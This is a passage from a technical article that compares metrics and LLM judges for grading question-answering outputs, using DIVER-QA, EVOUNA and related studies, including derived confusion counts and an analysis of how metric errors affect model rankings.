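Let $TA$ and $TR$ be the numbers of true accepts and true rejects, $FA$ and $FR$ the numbers of false accepts and false rejects, and $n$ the number of answers.

**Accuracy** is the share of answers on which the metric and the label agree:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{TA+TR}{n}$$

Every answer counts equally toward a metric's accuracy, so the more common label affects it most. If 95% of the answers are correct, the metric's handling of the incorrect ones can change its accuracy by at most five percentage points.

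**F1** combines precision and sensitivity, and simplifies to

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TA}{2\,TA+FA+FR}.$$

The F1 formula doesn't include true rejects. If a benchmark gained a thousand wrong answers and the metric rejected them all, the metric's F1 would stay the same.

**MCC** uses all four counts:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TA \cdot TR - FA \cdot FR}{\sqrt{(TA+FA)(TA+FR)(TR+FA)(TR+FR)}}$$

The numerator of MCC is positive if the metric accepts correct answers at a higher rate than incorrect ones, and zero if the rates are equal. For a metric that accepts everything, the formula gives 0/0. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, replace the empty cells with a tiny number and find that MCC approaches 0 as that number shrinks, so 0 is the sensible value to report.

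They also give the example of a classifier that gets 90 of 91 positive cases right and all 9 negative cases wrong. Its accuracy is 0.90 and its F1 is 0.95, but its MCC is −0.03. A grading metric with these counts would accept 99 of 100 answers, including all 9 incorrect ones, and reject one correct answer.

### DIVER-QA's results

Balamurali and Cheng tested nine metrics, two of them LLM judges. They turned every graded score into a verdict with a cutoff of 0.5.

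| Metric | MCC | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 0.0727 | 0.2853 | 0.0377 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.0619 | 0.2860 | 0.0420 |
| BERTScore | 0.2453 | 0.4876 | 0.4834 |
| BLEURT | 0.2453 | 0.4877 | 0.4834 |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 0.0042 | 0.5623 | 0.6784 |
| BEM | 0.5549 | 0.8230 | 0.8781 |
| NLI | 0.6536 | 0.8357 | 0.8778 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.6408 | 0.8360 | 0.8797 |
| NLI+lex | 0.6603 | 0.8450 | 0.8865 |

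The paper's abstract and conclusion give an accuracy of 89.9% for NLI+lex, but the table gives 84.5%, which is the figure to cite. The breakdown by candidate model doesn't explain the difference, because the highest accuracy there is 86.5%.

The BERTScore and BLEURT rows are also practically identical. Both accuracies correspond to 1,463 answers out of 3,000, truncated in one row and rounded in the other. Balamurali and Cheng say this isn't an error, because different scores can give the same verdicts after the cutoff. That is possible, but very unlikely for two metrics with different scales on all five question sets. The same set of scores probably got into both rows, so at least one row is doubtful.

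### The counts behind the table

An accuracy of 0.286 or 0.836 is hard to interpret without the prevalence. The paper doesn't state the prevalence, but it can be calculated from the two weakest metrics.

The published scores imply that people accepted 2,186 of the 3,000 answers, or 72.9%. Token F1 agreed with the labels on 28.53% of the answers, which is 856, and disagreed on 2,144. Its F1 score against the labels was 0.0377, so it must have correctly accepted 42 answers and correctly rejected 814. The published MCC is then possible only if all the errors are of one kind. If they are all false rejects, people accepted 2,186 answers, and if they are all false accepts, people accepted 42. The same calculation for ROUGE-L gives 2,186 or 50, so only 2,186 fits both metrics.

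Once we know the prevalence, we can calculate the counts for the other metrics. These counts don't appear in the paper, but they reproduce every figure in its results table to within 0.0001.

| Metric | True accepts | False accepts | False rejects | True rejects | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 42 | 0 | 2,144 | 814 | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| ROUGE-L | 47 | 3 | 2,139 | 811 | 0.022 | 0.996 |
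| BERTScore, BLEURT | 719 | 70 | 1,467 | 744 | 0.329 | 0.914 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,385 | 512 | 801 | 302 | 0.634 | 0.371 |
| BEM | 1,913 | 258 | 273 | 556 | 0.875 | 0.683 |
| NLI | 1,770 | 77 | 416 | 737 | 0.810 | 0.905 |
| GPT-4o | 1,799 | 105 | 387 | 709 | 0.823 | 0.871 |
| NLI+lex | 1,816 | 95 | 370 | 719 | 0.831 | 0.883 |
| *Accept everything* | 2,186 | 814 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

The hypothetical metric in the last row would have an accuracy of 0.729 and an F1 of 0.843. It would beat five of the nine metrics on both measures, and its F1 would be only 0.044 below the best. Anyone who saw only that F1 would probably think the metric was decent, but its MCC of 0 shows that it isn't.

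F1 also depends on which label is the target. If the task is to find incorrect answers, true rejects replace true accepts in the formula. The F1 of NLI+lex then falls from 0.887 to 0.756, and a metric that accepts every answer scores 0.

Swapping the numbers of false accepts and false rejects leaves accuracy, F1 and MCC unchanged, which is why each row above had two solutions. The published table therefore can't show whether a metric is too strict or too lenient, but the counts of each error can. BEM makes the two kinds of error about equally often, while NLI+lex makes almost four false rejects for every false accept. Someone who wants a training reward may prefer NLI+lex, since it accepts only 12% of the incorrect answers, while BEM accepts 32%.

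People agree with NLI+lex 95% of the time when it accepts an answer, but only 66% of the time when it rejects one, because 370 of the 1,089 answers it rejected were correct. If a researcher used this metric to collect a model's errors, about a third of the collected answers would be correct.

### How much depends on prevalence

Sensitivity and specificity each describe one group of answers, so they don't change merely because a benchmark contains more of one group. Their average, balanced accuracy, has the same advantage. Subtracting 1 from their sum gives Youden's $J$, which is 0 for a metric that accepts correct and incorrect answers at the same rate, and 1 for a perfect one. MCC is $J$ multiplied by a factor that depends on the mix of answers:

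$$\text{MCC} = J\,\sqrt{\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{q(1-q)}}$$

Here $\pi$ is the prevalence and $q$ is the share of answers the metric accepts. In the next table, the prevalence changes while the sensitivity and specificity of NLI+lex stay fixed.

| Prevalence | Accuracy | F1 | Kappa | MCC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.857 | 0.853 | 0.714 | 0.715 | 0.857 |
| 72.9% (DIVER-QA) | 0.845 | 0.887 | 0.646 | 0.660 | 0.857 |
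| 95% | 0.833 | 0.905 | 0.289 | 0.386 | 0.857 |

As prevalence rises, the same metric seems to get better on F1 and much worse on kappa and MCC. At 95% prevalence, accepting every answer would give an F1 of 0.974, higher than the metric's. MCC is still a good way to compare metrics on one set of answers, but a metric with an MCC of 0.66 on DIVER-QA and one with 0.39 on another benchmark might be equally good. In practice, sensitivity and specificity also vary between benchmarks, since some answers are harder to grade than others.

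Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend balanced accuracy as the main measure for choosing LLM judges. In one example, two judges look for safety violations in 1,000 responses, 83 of which are violations. Judge A has a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.85, while Judge B has 0.57 and 0.92. B scores higher on accuracy and F1, but A scores higher on balanced accuracy (0.81 to 0.75), and Collot and colleagues call A the better judge. The two have nearly the same MCC, calculated from the paper's counts (0.427 and 0.423).

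Whether A is better than B depends on how much each kind of error matters. A catches 16 more violations than B but raises 64 more false alarms. Balanced accuracy divides each kind of error by the size of its group, so one missed violation counts as much as 11 false alarms. That weighting may be right for safety, but it is still a choice. On DIVER-QA, one false accept counts as much as 2.7 false rejects, which is enough to change the order at the top. NLI+lex makes 46 fewer false rejects than plain NLI and 18 more false accepts. NLI+lex leads on accuracy, F1 and MCC, but the two are practically tied on balanced accuracy, with plain NLI ahead by 0.0005.

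Chicco and Jurman prefer MCC because it is high only if the metric does well on all four counts in the confusion matrix. Balanced accuracy can be high even when most of a metric's rejections are wrong, which happens easily when few answers are incorrect. Balanced accuracy describes how well a metric separates correct from incorrect answers, while MCC also reflects how reliable the metric's verdicts are on a particular mix of the two.

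### Kappa as a score for metrics

The formula for kappa from the previous section also works with the metric as one rater and the human label as the other. The result is closely related to MCC. Let $D = TA \cdot TR - FA \cdot FR$, $A = (TA+FA)(TR+FA)$ and $B = (TA+FR)(TR+FR)$. Then

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{D}{\sqrt{AB}}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{D}{(A+B)/2}.$$

MCC divides by the geometric mean of $A$ and $B$, and kappa divides by their arithmetic mean, which is never smaller. Kappa is therefore never further from zero than MCC, and the two are equal when false accepts and false rejects are equally common. For NLI+lex they are close, with kappa at 0.646 and MCC at 0.660. For BERTScore, which rejects far more answers than people do, kappa is 0.158 and MCC is 0.245.

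This difference can be misleading. Delgado and Tibau (2019), in *Why Cohen’s Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification*, found that kappa and MCC usually move together, but that with unbalanced classes a worse classifier can get the higher kappa. Collot and colleagues also object to kappa on principle, because it corrects for chance agreement between two fallible raters, which they consider unnecessary when one side is the truth. The objection is weaker for human labels, which contain errors, but kappa doesn't correct those errors. MCC is the better choice for scoring a metric, and kappa is useful mainly for comparing the result with agreement among annotators.

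Leaving out kappa doesn't solve the problem of skewed labels. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) uses raw agreement, PABAK and AC1 instead of kappa for its human validation sets, but these measures can hide disagreement about the rare label, as in the clinical trial example.

Agreement and kappa also have to be computed on the same items. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 LLM judges on pairs of chatbot replies from the MT-Bench benchmark, where people chose the better reply or declared a tie. They report that 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48, but their agreement rate leaves out the pairs that people called ties, while kappa apparently includes them. If the three labels are about equally common, as the paper describes them, 85% agreement on all pairs would give a kappa of about 0.78, so the ties probably explain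 most of the gap. For NLI+lex, where both figures cover the same 3,000 answers, 84.5% agreement goes with a kappa of 0.65.

### The cutoff of 0.5

Token F1 accepted only 42 answers, and all 42 were correct. Hardly any long answer on DIVER-QA can score above 0.5, so the 0.5 cutoff rejects nearly everything. *CFMatch* (2024) gives an example of a candidate answer whose token F1 passes at a cutoff of 0.3 and fails at 0.5.

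A cutoff has no meaning apart from the scale of the scores. In *RECOM* (2026), a study of metrics on Reddit questions, the average BERTScore of real answers was between 85.3% and 86.6%, while answers paired with the wrong references averaged 84.2%. On that scale, a cutoff of 0.5 would accept practically everything, including answers to other questions. Zhang and colleagues recommend rescaling a raw score $R$ with a baseline $b$, the average score of unrelated sentences:

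$$\hat{R} = \frac{R-b}{1-b}$$

If BERTScore were rescaled with 0.842 as the baseline, the real answers in *RECOM* would average between 0.07 and 0.15, and a cutoff of 0.5 would reject most of them. Rescaling keeps the answers in the same order but makes the same cutoff far too strict instead of far too lenient. In DIVER-QA, where BERTScore used a different underlying model, a cutoff of 0.5 accepted 26% of the answers, so BERTScore's accuracy of 0.488 there depends as much on the cutoff as on the metric.

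One remedy is to tune the cutoff for each metric. Researchers set aside some labelled answers, find the cutoff that works best on them (Collot and colleagues suggest the one with the highest $J$), and then test the metric on the rest. If they tune and test on the same labels, they partly fit the cutoff to chance features of those labels, and the result overstates how well the metric performs. In a benchmark like DIVER-QA, all five answers to a question should go on the same side of the split, because they share a reference answer and tend to pose similar difficulties. To use every label for testing, researchers can divide the 600 questions into five groups, tune on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on every group.

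The best cutoff also depends on what the tuning maximises. At a prevalence of 72.9%, a weak metric may reach its highest accuracy with a cutoff that accepts every answer. Maximising $J$ instead avoids this.

On Bulian and colleagues' short answers, tuning the cutoff raised token F1's accuracy from 76.0% to 82.9%, but BERTScore's only from 70.3% to 70.9% and BEM's from 89.7% to 89.8%. Token F1's main problem had been a bad cutoff, whereas BERTScore often scored wrong answers higher than right ones, which changing the cutoff can't fix.

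If a metric scores a wrong answer above a correct one, no cutoff can classify both correctly. For example, if the reference answer is "Ed Wood", the wrong answer "Ed Harris" has a token F1 of 0.5, while an 18-word sentence that correctly names Ed Wood has 0.2. Any cutoff that accepts the sentence also accepts "Ed Harris". Tuning the cutoff would probably improve token F1's results on DIVER-QA, but it can't remove the effect of answer length.

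The other remedy is to use a measure that needs no cutoff, such as the area under the ROC curve. The curve plots sensitivity against the share of incorrect answers that the metric accepts, for every possible cutoff. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect order, and rescaling the scores doesn't change it. Balamurali and Cheng don't report it, so we can't tell from their results how well BERTScore or token F1 orders the answers.

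Chicco and Jurman (2023), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, point out that the area under the ROC curve doesn't measure precision or how often a rejection is right. They also object that it includes a region where sensitivity and specificity are both below 0.5, which accounts for 0.25 of the total area of 0.834 in their example. That objection matters less when comparing metrics, because every curve above the diagonal includes the same 0.25. A more practical limitation is that grading answers requires a cutoff, and a metric with a high area may do badly at the one its user chooses. For a judge that returns only yes or no, the curve has a single point between its two ends, and the area equals the balanced accuracy.

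### Judges that may output only one token

Llama-3.1-8B accepted 63.4% of the correct answers and 62.9% of the incorrect ones, so accepting answers at random at a similar rate would have worked about as well. Its MCC of 0.004 reflects this, but its accuracy of 0.562 and F1 of 0.678 look like the results of a mediocre judge.

Balamurali and Cheng blame the output format. They used constrained decoding, which blocks every token except the permitted ones, here "1" and "0". A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and if it was about to begin an explanation, "1" and "0" may both have been very unlikely. The choice between them may then reflect a general preference for one digit more than any judgment of the answer. The format also leaves the model no room to reason before it decides. GPT-4o reached an MCC of 0.641 under the same constraint, so a stronger model can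 handle it.

The format can't be the whole explanation, though. Thakur and colleagues told the same Llama model to reply with a single word, "correct" or "incorrect", when it graded TriviaQA answers. Its agreement with people was 0.77 on Scott's pi, which is Fleiss' kappa for two raters. But the answers in their setup were also shorter, the verdicts were words instead of digits, and the prompt was based on their guidelines for human annotators. Any of these differences might have helped. An MCC so close to zero would also result if the file matched verdicts to the wrong answers.

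Such failures are easy to detect before a full run. Researchers can give the judge exact copies of the reference answers and some answers to unrelated questions, and check that it accepts the copies and rejects the unrelated answers. They can also let it reply freely to a few dozen answers and compare those verdicts with the constrained ones. If the two often differ, the judge should write its reasoning before giving the verdict.

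NLI+lex did slightly better than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o was restricted to a one-digit output and tested with only one prompt. Balamurali and Cheng acknowledge that other prompts might improve the judges. They didn't test a judge that reasons before it answers, or any of the much stronger models released since.

### How NLI+lex works, and the role of the question

NLI+lex combines the two signals introduced earlier, the entailment probability $s$ and the flag $m$, which is 1 if the candidate answer contains the reference word for word and 0 if it doesn't. The entailment probability comes from an off-the-shelf NLI model that its developers trained on 885,242 pairs of texts from 33 datasets. Logistic regression combines the signals:

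$$z = w_1 s + w_2 m, \qquad P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The metric accepts the answer if $P$ is above 0.5, which means if $z$ is above 0. As printed, the formula can't be complete. Both signals are supposed to count in favour of an answer, so both weights should be positive, and $z$ would then be above 0 for every answer. But NLI+lex rejected 1,089 answers. The fitted model must contain a negative constant $c$, which standard software adds by default:

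$$z = c + w_1 s + w_2 m$$

In this form, the metric is an NLI score with two cutoffs. Suppose that $c = -2$, $w_1 = 4$ and $w_2 = 1.5$ (invented values, since the paper doesn't list the fitted ones). An answer that doesn't contain the reference then needs an entailment probability above 0.5, while one that does contain it needs a probability above only 0.125. With the lower cutoff, the metric accepts long answers that state the fact plainly but get a low NLI score. It also accepts some wrong answers that mention the reference for another reason, such as "Paris, after Athens withdrew". The 46 additional true accepts and 18 additional false accepts compared with plain NLI are consistent with this pattern.

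*Grounded Keys-to-Text Generation* (2022) had already put the question in front of both answers. For one question, it compared "What sport did Mr. Kenny Jay play? professional wrestling" with the same question followed by "wrestler". It scored entailment as 1 and contradiction as 0, and used BERTScore to decide the neutral cases. It put the reference first, so it tested entailment in the opposite direction to NLI+lex and could accept a vague answer.

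The four best metrics on DIVER-QA all receive the question, and the four that don't all have accuracies below 0.49. The question is bound to help with answers like the one about Derrickson and Wood, which no metric can match to "yes" without it. But the four metrics without the question are also hurt most by the fixed cutoff, and two of them by the length of the answers, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gap is due to the question.

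Bulian and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment, changing only the input of one classifier. Adding the question gained 1.4 points on short answers. Adding the source passage as well removed 1.2 of those points, perhaps because the passage is long and mostly irrelevant. Running the same NLI model on DIVER-QA's 3,000 answers with and without the question would directly measure how much the question helps on longer answers.

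### Averages over question sets

The overall accuracy of NLI+lex, 0.845, is an average over five question sets, and accuracy varies widely among them. The leading metrics have accuracies above 0.9 on *SQuAD* but only 0.65 to 0.74 on MedQA, so the average would badly mislead a hospital that wanted to grade medical answers. Judging BEM by its results on *SQuAD* would also be misleading, because its training data may give it an advantage there.

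Token F1 and ROUGE-L have an F1 of 0.000 on MedQA, so they must have rejected every correct answer. Balamurali and Cheng attribute the zeros to cutting the scores off after four decimals, but a single true accept among the 600 answers would give an F1 of at least $2/(2+599)$, or 0.003, which would still show at four decimals.

They also suggest relying on accuracy and F1 for SQuAD and MedQA, because MCC is less informative when verdicts vary little. But when a set has few incorrect answers, a metric can get high accuracy and F1 just by accepting every answer.

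Pooling the sets can even create agreement that exists in none of them. Suppose a benchmark has two sets of 600 answers, and people accept 97% of the first set and 50% of the second. A useless metric accepts everything in the first set and rejects everything in the second, perhaps because it can't handle the second set's specialist vocabulary. Its MCC is 0 on each set. On the combined 1,200 answers, its MCC is 0.53 and its balanced accuracy is 0.80, because it accepts only answers from the set where people accept more. Researchers should therefore calculate MCC and balanced accuracy within each set and then average the results.

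Results also vary by candidate model. GPT-4o reached an MCC of 0.678 on Llama-3-8B's answers, while NLI+lex never exceeded 0.673 on any model, which contradicts Balamurali and Cheng's claim that NLI+lex is superior for every model. Whether such small gaps are meaningful, including NLI+lex's overall lead of 27 verdicts over GPT-4o, depends on the number of labels, which a later section covers.

### What to report

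A report should first give the four counts (true and false positives and negatives) for each metric and question set, because every measure for yes/no verdicts can be calculated from them. They take up little space, and readers who care more about one kind of error can apply their own weights. The report should also give sensitivity and specificity, with either MCC or balanced accuracy as a single figure for comparison, chosen before the results are in. Accuracy is worth including because most readers understand it, but only beside the accuracy that a metric would get by accepting every answer. F1 adds little to these measures.

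For metrics with graded scores, researchers should also report the area under the ROC curve, the cutoff, and how they chose it. Thakur and colleagues also recommend reading a sample of the errors, which no measure can replace. On DIVER-QA, a useful sample would come from the 370 correct answers that NLI+lex rejected, which make up four-fifths of its mistakes.

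## Does a metric that agrees with people on single answers also rank models as they do?

A metric that agrees with people on single answers does not necessarily rank models as they do. A model's score depends on how far the metric's false accepts and false rejects cancel out, and the ranking depends on whether these errors affect all models alike. Agreement on single answers measures neither. On DIVER-QA, NLI+lex gives 465 wrong verdicts and BEM gives 531. But most of NLI+lex's errors are false rejects, so it would mark 63.7% of the answers correct, when people accepted 72.9%. BEM's false accepts and false rejects almost cancel out, so it would mark 72.4% correct.

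In general, the metric's score minus the human score is

$$\frac{FA-FR}{n},$$

while accuracy depends on the sum $FA+FR$.

### The expected score of a model

Suppose people would accept a share $p$ of a model's answers, which we can call its true accuracy. A metric with sensitivity $Se$ and specificity $Sp$ accepts a share $Se$ of these answers and $1-Sp$ of the others, so its expected score for the model is

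$$s = Se \cdot p + (1-Sp)(1-p) = (1-Sp) + J\,p,$$

where $J = Se + Sp - 1$ is Youden's $J$ from the previous section. With the sensitivity of 0.831 and specificity of 0.883 that NLI+lex has on DIVER-QA, the formula gives these scores:

| True accuracy | Expected score from NLI+lex |
|---|---|
| 0% | 11.7% |
| 30% | 33.1% |
| 60% | 54.5% |
| 90% | 75.9% |
| 100% | 83.1% |

The score rises linearly with $p$, with slope $J$, here 0.714. A gap of 30 points between two models shrinks to about 21, but the better model still scores higher. The metric overstates the accuracy of models below about 41% and understates that of models above it, so a fixed correction, such as adding nine points to every score, would be wrong for most models. Solving the formula for $p$ gives a better correction, which the next section covers.

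The slope matters more than the level. Llama-3.1-8B, the judge that accepted correct and incorrect answers at almost the same rate, has a $J$ of about 0.005, so it would give a model with no correct answers 62.9% and a perfect model 63.4%. Its overall score on DIVER-QA is 63.2%, almost the same as the 63.7% from NLI+lex, so readers can't tell from the overall scores that NLI+lex is useful and Llama-3.1-8B is useless.

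### When error rates differ between models

A metric is sure to rank models as people do only if it has the same sensitivity and specificity for every model. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove in *LLMs Judging LLMs* that if a judge gives one of two grades, has the same error rates for all candidate models and does better than chance, its scores reveal the true ranking, given enough questions, even if nobody knows the error rates. They also show that if a judge's error rates differ only when it grades its own answers, the ranking can still be recovered, but this requires at least two judges and four candidate models.

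Small differences in a metric's error rates between models can reverse their ranking. Suppose model A has a true accuracy of 70% and writes short answers, and the metric accepts 90% of its correct ones (the metric's sensitivity). Model B has a true accuracy of 72% but writes long answers, and the metric accepts only 80% of its correct ones. If the metric rejects 88.3% of wrong answers from both models (its specificity), A scores 66.5% and B scores 60.9%, almost six points lower even though B is more accurate. At this level of accuracy, each point of difference in sensitivity offsets about one point of difference in true accuracy.

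A metric can apply the same procedure to every answer and still have different error rates for different models, because the models write different answers. Thakur and colleagues sorted one model's wrong answers by type and checked how often GPT-4 Turbo rejected each type. It rejected 98% of answers that named the wrong thing but only 34% of underspecified ones, such as "Edward" and "Mary" in a list of Tudor monarchs that should have said "Edward VI" and "Mary I". If two models were both right 70% of the time, and the first model's errors all named the wrong thing, this judge would add about half a percentage point to the first model's score. If half of the second model's errors were underspecified answers, the judge would add about ten points to its score.

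With more than two grades, a judge can rank two models wrongly even if it treats them identically. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a partial one 0.5 and a wrong one 0, and a judge is perfect except that it always gives partial answers full marks. Model A has 60% correct and 40% wrong answers, for a true score of 0.60. Model B has 30% correct, 50% partial and 20% wrong, for a true score of 0.55. The judge gives A 0.60 and B 0.80, which reverses their order. Vossler and colleagues prove that with three or more grades, equal error rates no longer guarantee that the ranking can be recovered. This is one advantage of yes/no labels, despite the limits described in an earlier section.

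### Measures for whole models

Kendall's tau is the usual measure of how well two rankings agree. Take every pair of models, and let $C$ be the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and $D$ the number that they put in opposite orders. With $n$ models and no ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Tau is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one reverses the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Pairwise ranking accuracy is $C/(C+D)$, so without ties $\tau$ is twice this accuracy minus 1. Five models form ten pairs. If a metric orders one pair differently from people, its pairwise accuracy is 90% and its tau is 0.8.

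When models tie, a common variant called tau-b reduces the denominator. If $N$ is the number of pairs and $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the numbers of pairs tied in each ranking, then

$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(N-T_1)(N-T_2)}}.$$

Some papers instead report Spearman's rho, the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks. It penalises one model far out of place more than several small swaps. All these measures depend only on the order of the scores, so a metric that scores every model 20 points too low can still have a tau of 1. A meta-evaluation should therefore also report the average and largest differences between the metric's scores and the human ones.

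### How two new models upset a ranking

String matching used to rank question-answering systems tolerably well. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) documented how this changed in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*. They sampled 301 questions from a version of Natural Questions that gives the system no passage to answer from, and collected answers from 12 models. Ten were specialised systems that retrieved Wikipedia passages and gave short answers. The other two were versions of InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. One saw only the question (zero-shot), and the other also saw 64 example questions with answers (few-shot).

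The 12 models gave 1,490 distinct answers. Two annotators, who were also authors on the paper, judged whether each answer was correct. They could search the web but saw neither the reference answer nor the model's name. They disagreed on 202 answers (13.6%), which a third annotator settled. Most of these disagreements involved questions that were ambiguous, asked for a list or depended on the date. Kappa was 72.8%, lower than in most studies where annotators compare an answer with a reference.

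Exact match gave the zero-shot InstructGPT 12.6%, the lowest score of all. People gave it 71.4%, level with one of the best specialised systems. The few-shot version rose from 33.9%, second to last, to 75.8%, the highest human score. Kamalloo and colleagues calculated tau for four metrics against the human ranking. Their published scores also allow the calculation to be repeated without the two InstructGPT versions:

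| Metric | Tau, all 12 models | Tau, 10 specialised systems |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT as judge | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| BEM | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Token F1 | 0.37 | 0.84 |
| Exact match | 0.23 | 0.66 |

For exact match on all 12 models, $C$ is 39 and $D$ is 24, and 17 of the 24 wrongly ordered pairs include an InstructGPT version. The ten specialised systems answered in a similar style, so exact match was too strict with all of them to a similar degree, and its ranking of them was usable. A researcher who had tested token F1 on those ten alone would have found a tau of 0.84 and might have trusted it for the next model too. That test couldn't have revealed the problem, because none of the ten wrote long answers.

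The two better metrics also misranked the two versions of InstructGPT. People scored the few-shot version 4.4 points above the zero-shot one, but BEM put the zero-shot version 4 points ahead, and the InstructGPT judge put it 9.3 points ahead. Part of the reason is that the zero-shot answers were long and often contained invented detail. People rejected 86 of them, and Kamalloo and colleagues found that 47 of these made claims they couldn't trace to any source. The InstructGPT judge accepted 30 of the 47, BEM accepted 18, and a GPT-4 judge accepted nine. The InstructGPT judge's specificity on the zero-shot answers was therefore at most 65%.

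Exact match rejected 493 answers that people accepted, about half of them because the reference answer was given in different words. BEM still rejected 217 of these answers, the InstructGPT judge 149 and GPT-4 137.

A second experiment used 444 questions from a 2002 competition, whose reference answers are search patterns that cover several wordings. Seven of the models answered them, and all the metrics again ranked these models as people did, except for the two InstructGPT versions. Kamalloo and colleagues also report that these two beat the best system of 2002 only under human grading. That comparison is weaker because people apparently graded only the newer models' answers, while the 2002 system's score still came from the patterns. Regrading only some of the models can also give them unequal error rates.

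### EVOUNA

The same year, Wang and colleagues built a much larger benchmark, EVOUNA, and released the labels for others to test metrics on. They started with 3,610 questions from Natural Questions and 2,000 from TriviaQA. They removed questions with changing answers or badly malformed references, which left 3,020 and 1,938. References with ordinary factual errors stayed in, and the labels follow them. Five models answered every question, giving 24,790 answers:

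- DPR+FiD, a specialised system that retrieves passages and writes a short answer
- GPT-3.5, which is the same model as the InstructGPT in the previous experiment
- ChatGPT-3.5
- ChatGPT-4
- Bing Chat, which could search the web

The authors labelled the answers themselves, with the reference answers in front of them. Under their guideline, an answer is incorrect if it names too few items or is misspelled, and only the direct answer counts, not any explanation after it. A second person also labelled 500 answers from each of the ten combinations of model and question set. The table gives kappa and how often the second person's label matched the original.

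| Candidate model | Kappa, Natural Questions | Match | Kappa, TriviaQA | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR+FiD | 0.911 | 96.3% | 1.000 | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.924 | 96.8% | 0.984 | 99.4% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 0.904 | 95.6% | 0.966 | 98.8% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 0.888 | 96.6% | 0.991 | 99.8% |
| Bing Chat | 0.864 | 95.5% | 0.992 | 99.8% |

These are high figures, and no metric reached 95% on any model's answers to Natural Questions. But the division of labour is a problem for rankings. One annotator labelled the answers of DPR+FiD, GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-3.5, another those of ChatGPT-4, and a third those of Bing Chat. If the third annotator was a little more lenient than the second, Bing Chat would look a little better than it was. On Natural Questions, people put Bing Chat only 1.1 points above ChatGPT-4, and the second opinions would have lowered both scores by about two points. The order of these two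 models is therefore uncertain, even though thousands of labels support it. (Other researchers have since revised some of the labels, as a later section explains.)

Wang and colleagues tested three main metrics: string matching, BERTScore, and GPT-3.5 as a judge that answered yes or no. For string matching they used exact match on DPR+FiD's short answers and the looser version described earlier on the others. These are the scores in percent:

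| Candidate model | People, Natural Questions | String matching | GPT-3.5 judge | People, TriviaQA | String matching | GPT-3.5 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 79.9 | 65.4 | 54.1 | 89.6 | 81.6 | 72.8 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 78.8 | 61.8 | 66.2 | 90.2 | 82.1 | 85.8 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 73.0 | 57.9 | 63.0 | 84.5 | 76.7 | 81.0 |
| DPR+FiD | 68.9 | 59.2 | 67.3 | 81.5 | 73.5 | 79.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.5 | 50.7 | 58.8 | 78.4 | 71.0 | 72.2 |

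On Natural Questions, string matching reverses the human order of one pair, ChatGPT-3.5 and DPR+FiD, so its tau is 0.8. On TriviaQA it puts every pair in the human order, so its tau is 1. The paper nevertheless states that no metric ranks the models as people do. It prints two conflicting sets of human scores, but string matching matches the human order on TriviaQA with either set. The table above uses the more reliable set, because only that set fits the precision and recall that the paper reports for the judge.

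The GPT-3.5 judge has a tau of −0.2 on Natural Questions, so it put more pairs of models in the wrong order than in the right one. Yet its accuracy on single answers there averages 82%, only about two points below string matching. The score formula explains how both can be true. In the next table, the sensitivity is the judge's published recall, and the specificity is derived from the published precision and the human score.

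| Candidate model | Average answer length (tokens) | Judge's sensitivity | Judge's specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR+FiD | 4.8 | 94% | 92% |
| GPT-3.5 | 31.4 | 83% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 41.9 | 81% | 86% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 39.9 | 80% | 85% |
| Bing Chat | 49.7 | 65% | 88% |

The judge accepted 94% of the correct answers from DPR+FiD but only 65% of those from Bing Chat. That difference lowers Bing Chat's score by more than 20 points, far more than its real lead of 11. String matching also rejects correct answers, but more evenly across models. It accepts between 76% and 85% of each model's correct answers and hardly ever accepts a wrong one.

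Answer length is probably the main reason for the judge's uneven strictness. The judge was 90% accurate on answers of up to 35 tokens, 71% on answers of 36 to 70, and 40% on the longest. Wang and colleagues had already removed Bing Chat's source citations and its closing questions ("Is there anything else you would like to know?"), in case the judge tried to answer them.

Changing the prompt so that the judge reasoned step by step before its verdict raised its accuracy on Bing Chat's answers from 69.5% to 80.4%, but lowered it on DPR+FiD's from 93.6% to 90.2%. The published accuracy and F1 imply that Bing Chat's score rose from 54% to about 72%, so Bing Chat no longer ranked last. Asking for the verdict before the reason lowered accuracy on Bing Chat's answers to 55.6%.

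Both studies used GPT-3.5 as judge and as candidate. Kamalloo and colleagues' judge scored the zero-shot model almost six points higher than people did, while Wang and colleagues' judge scored it almost seven points lower. The questions came from the same source, but the prompts and the rules for human labelling differed. Kamalloo and colleagues asked the judge only whether the candidate answer was correct, whereas Wang and colleagues told it to decide according to the reference answers. A judge's leniency therefore depends on the whole setup, and researchers can't assume it will be the same in another paper.

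### High agreement and wrong scores

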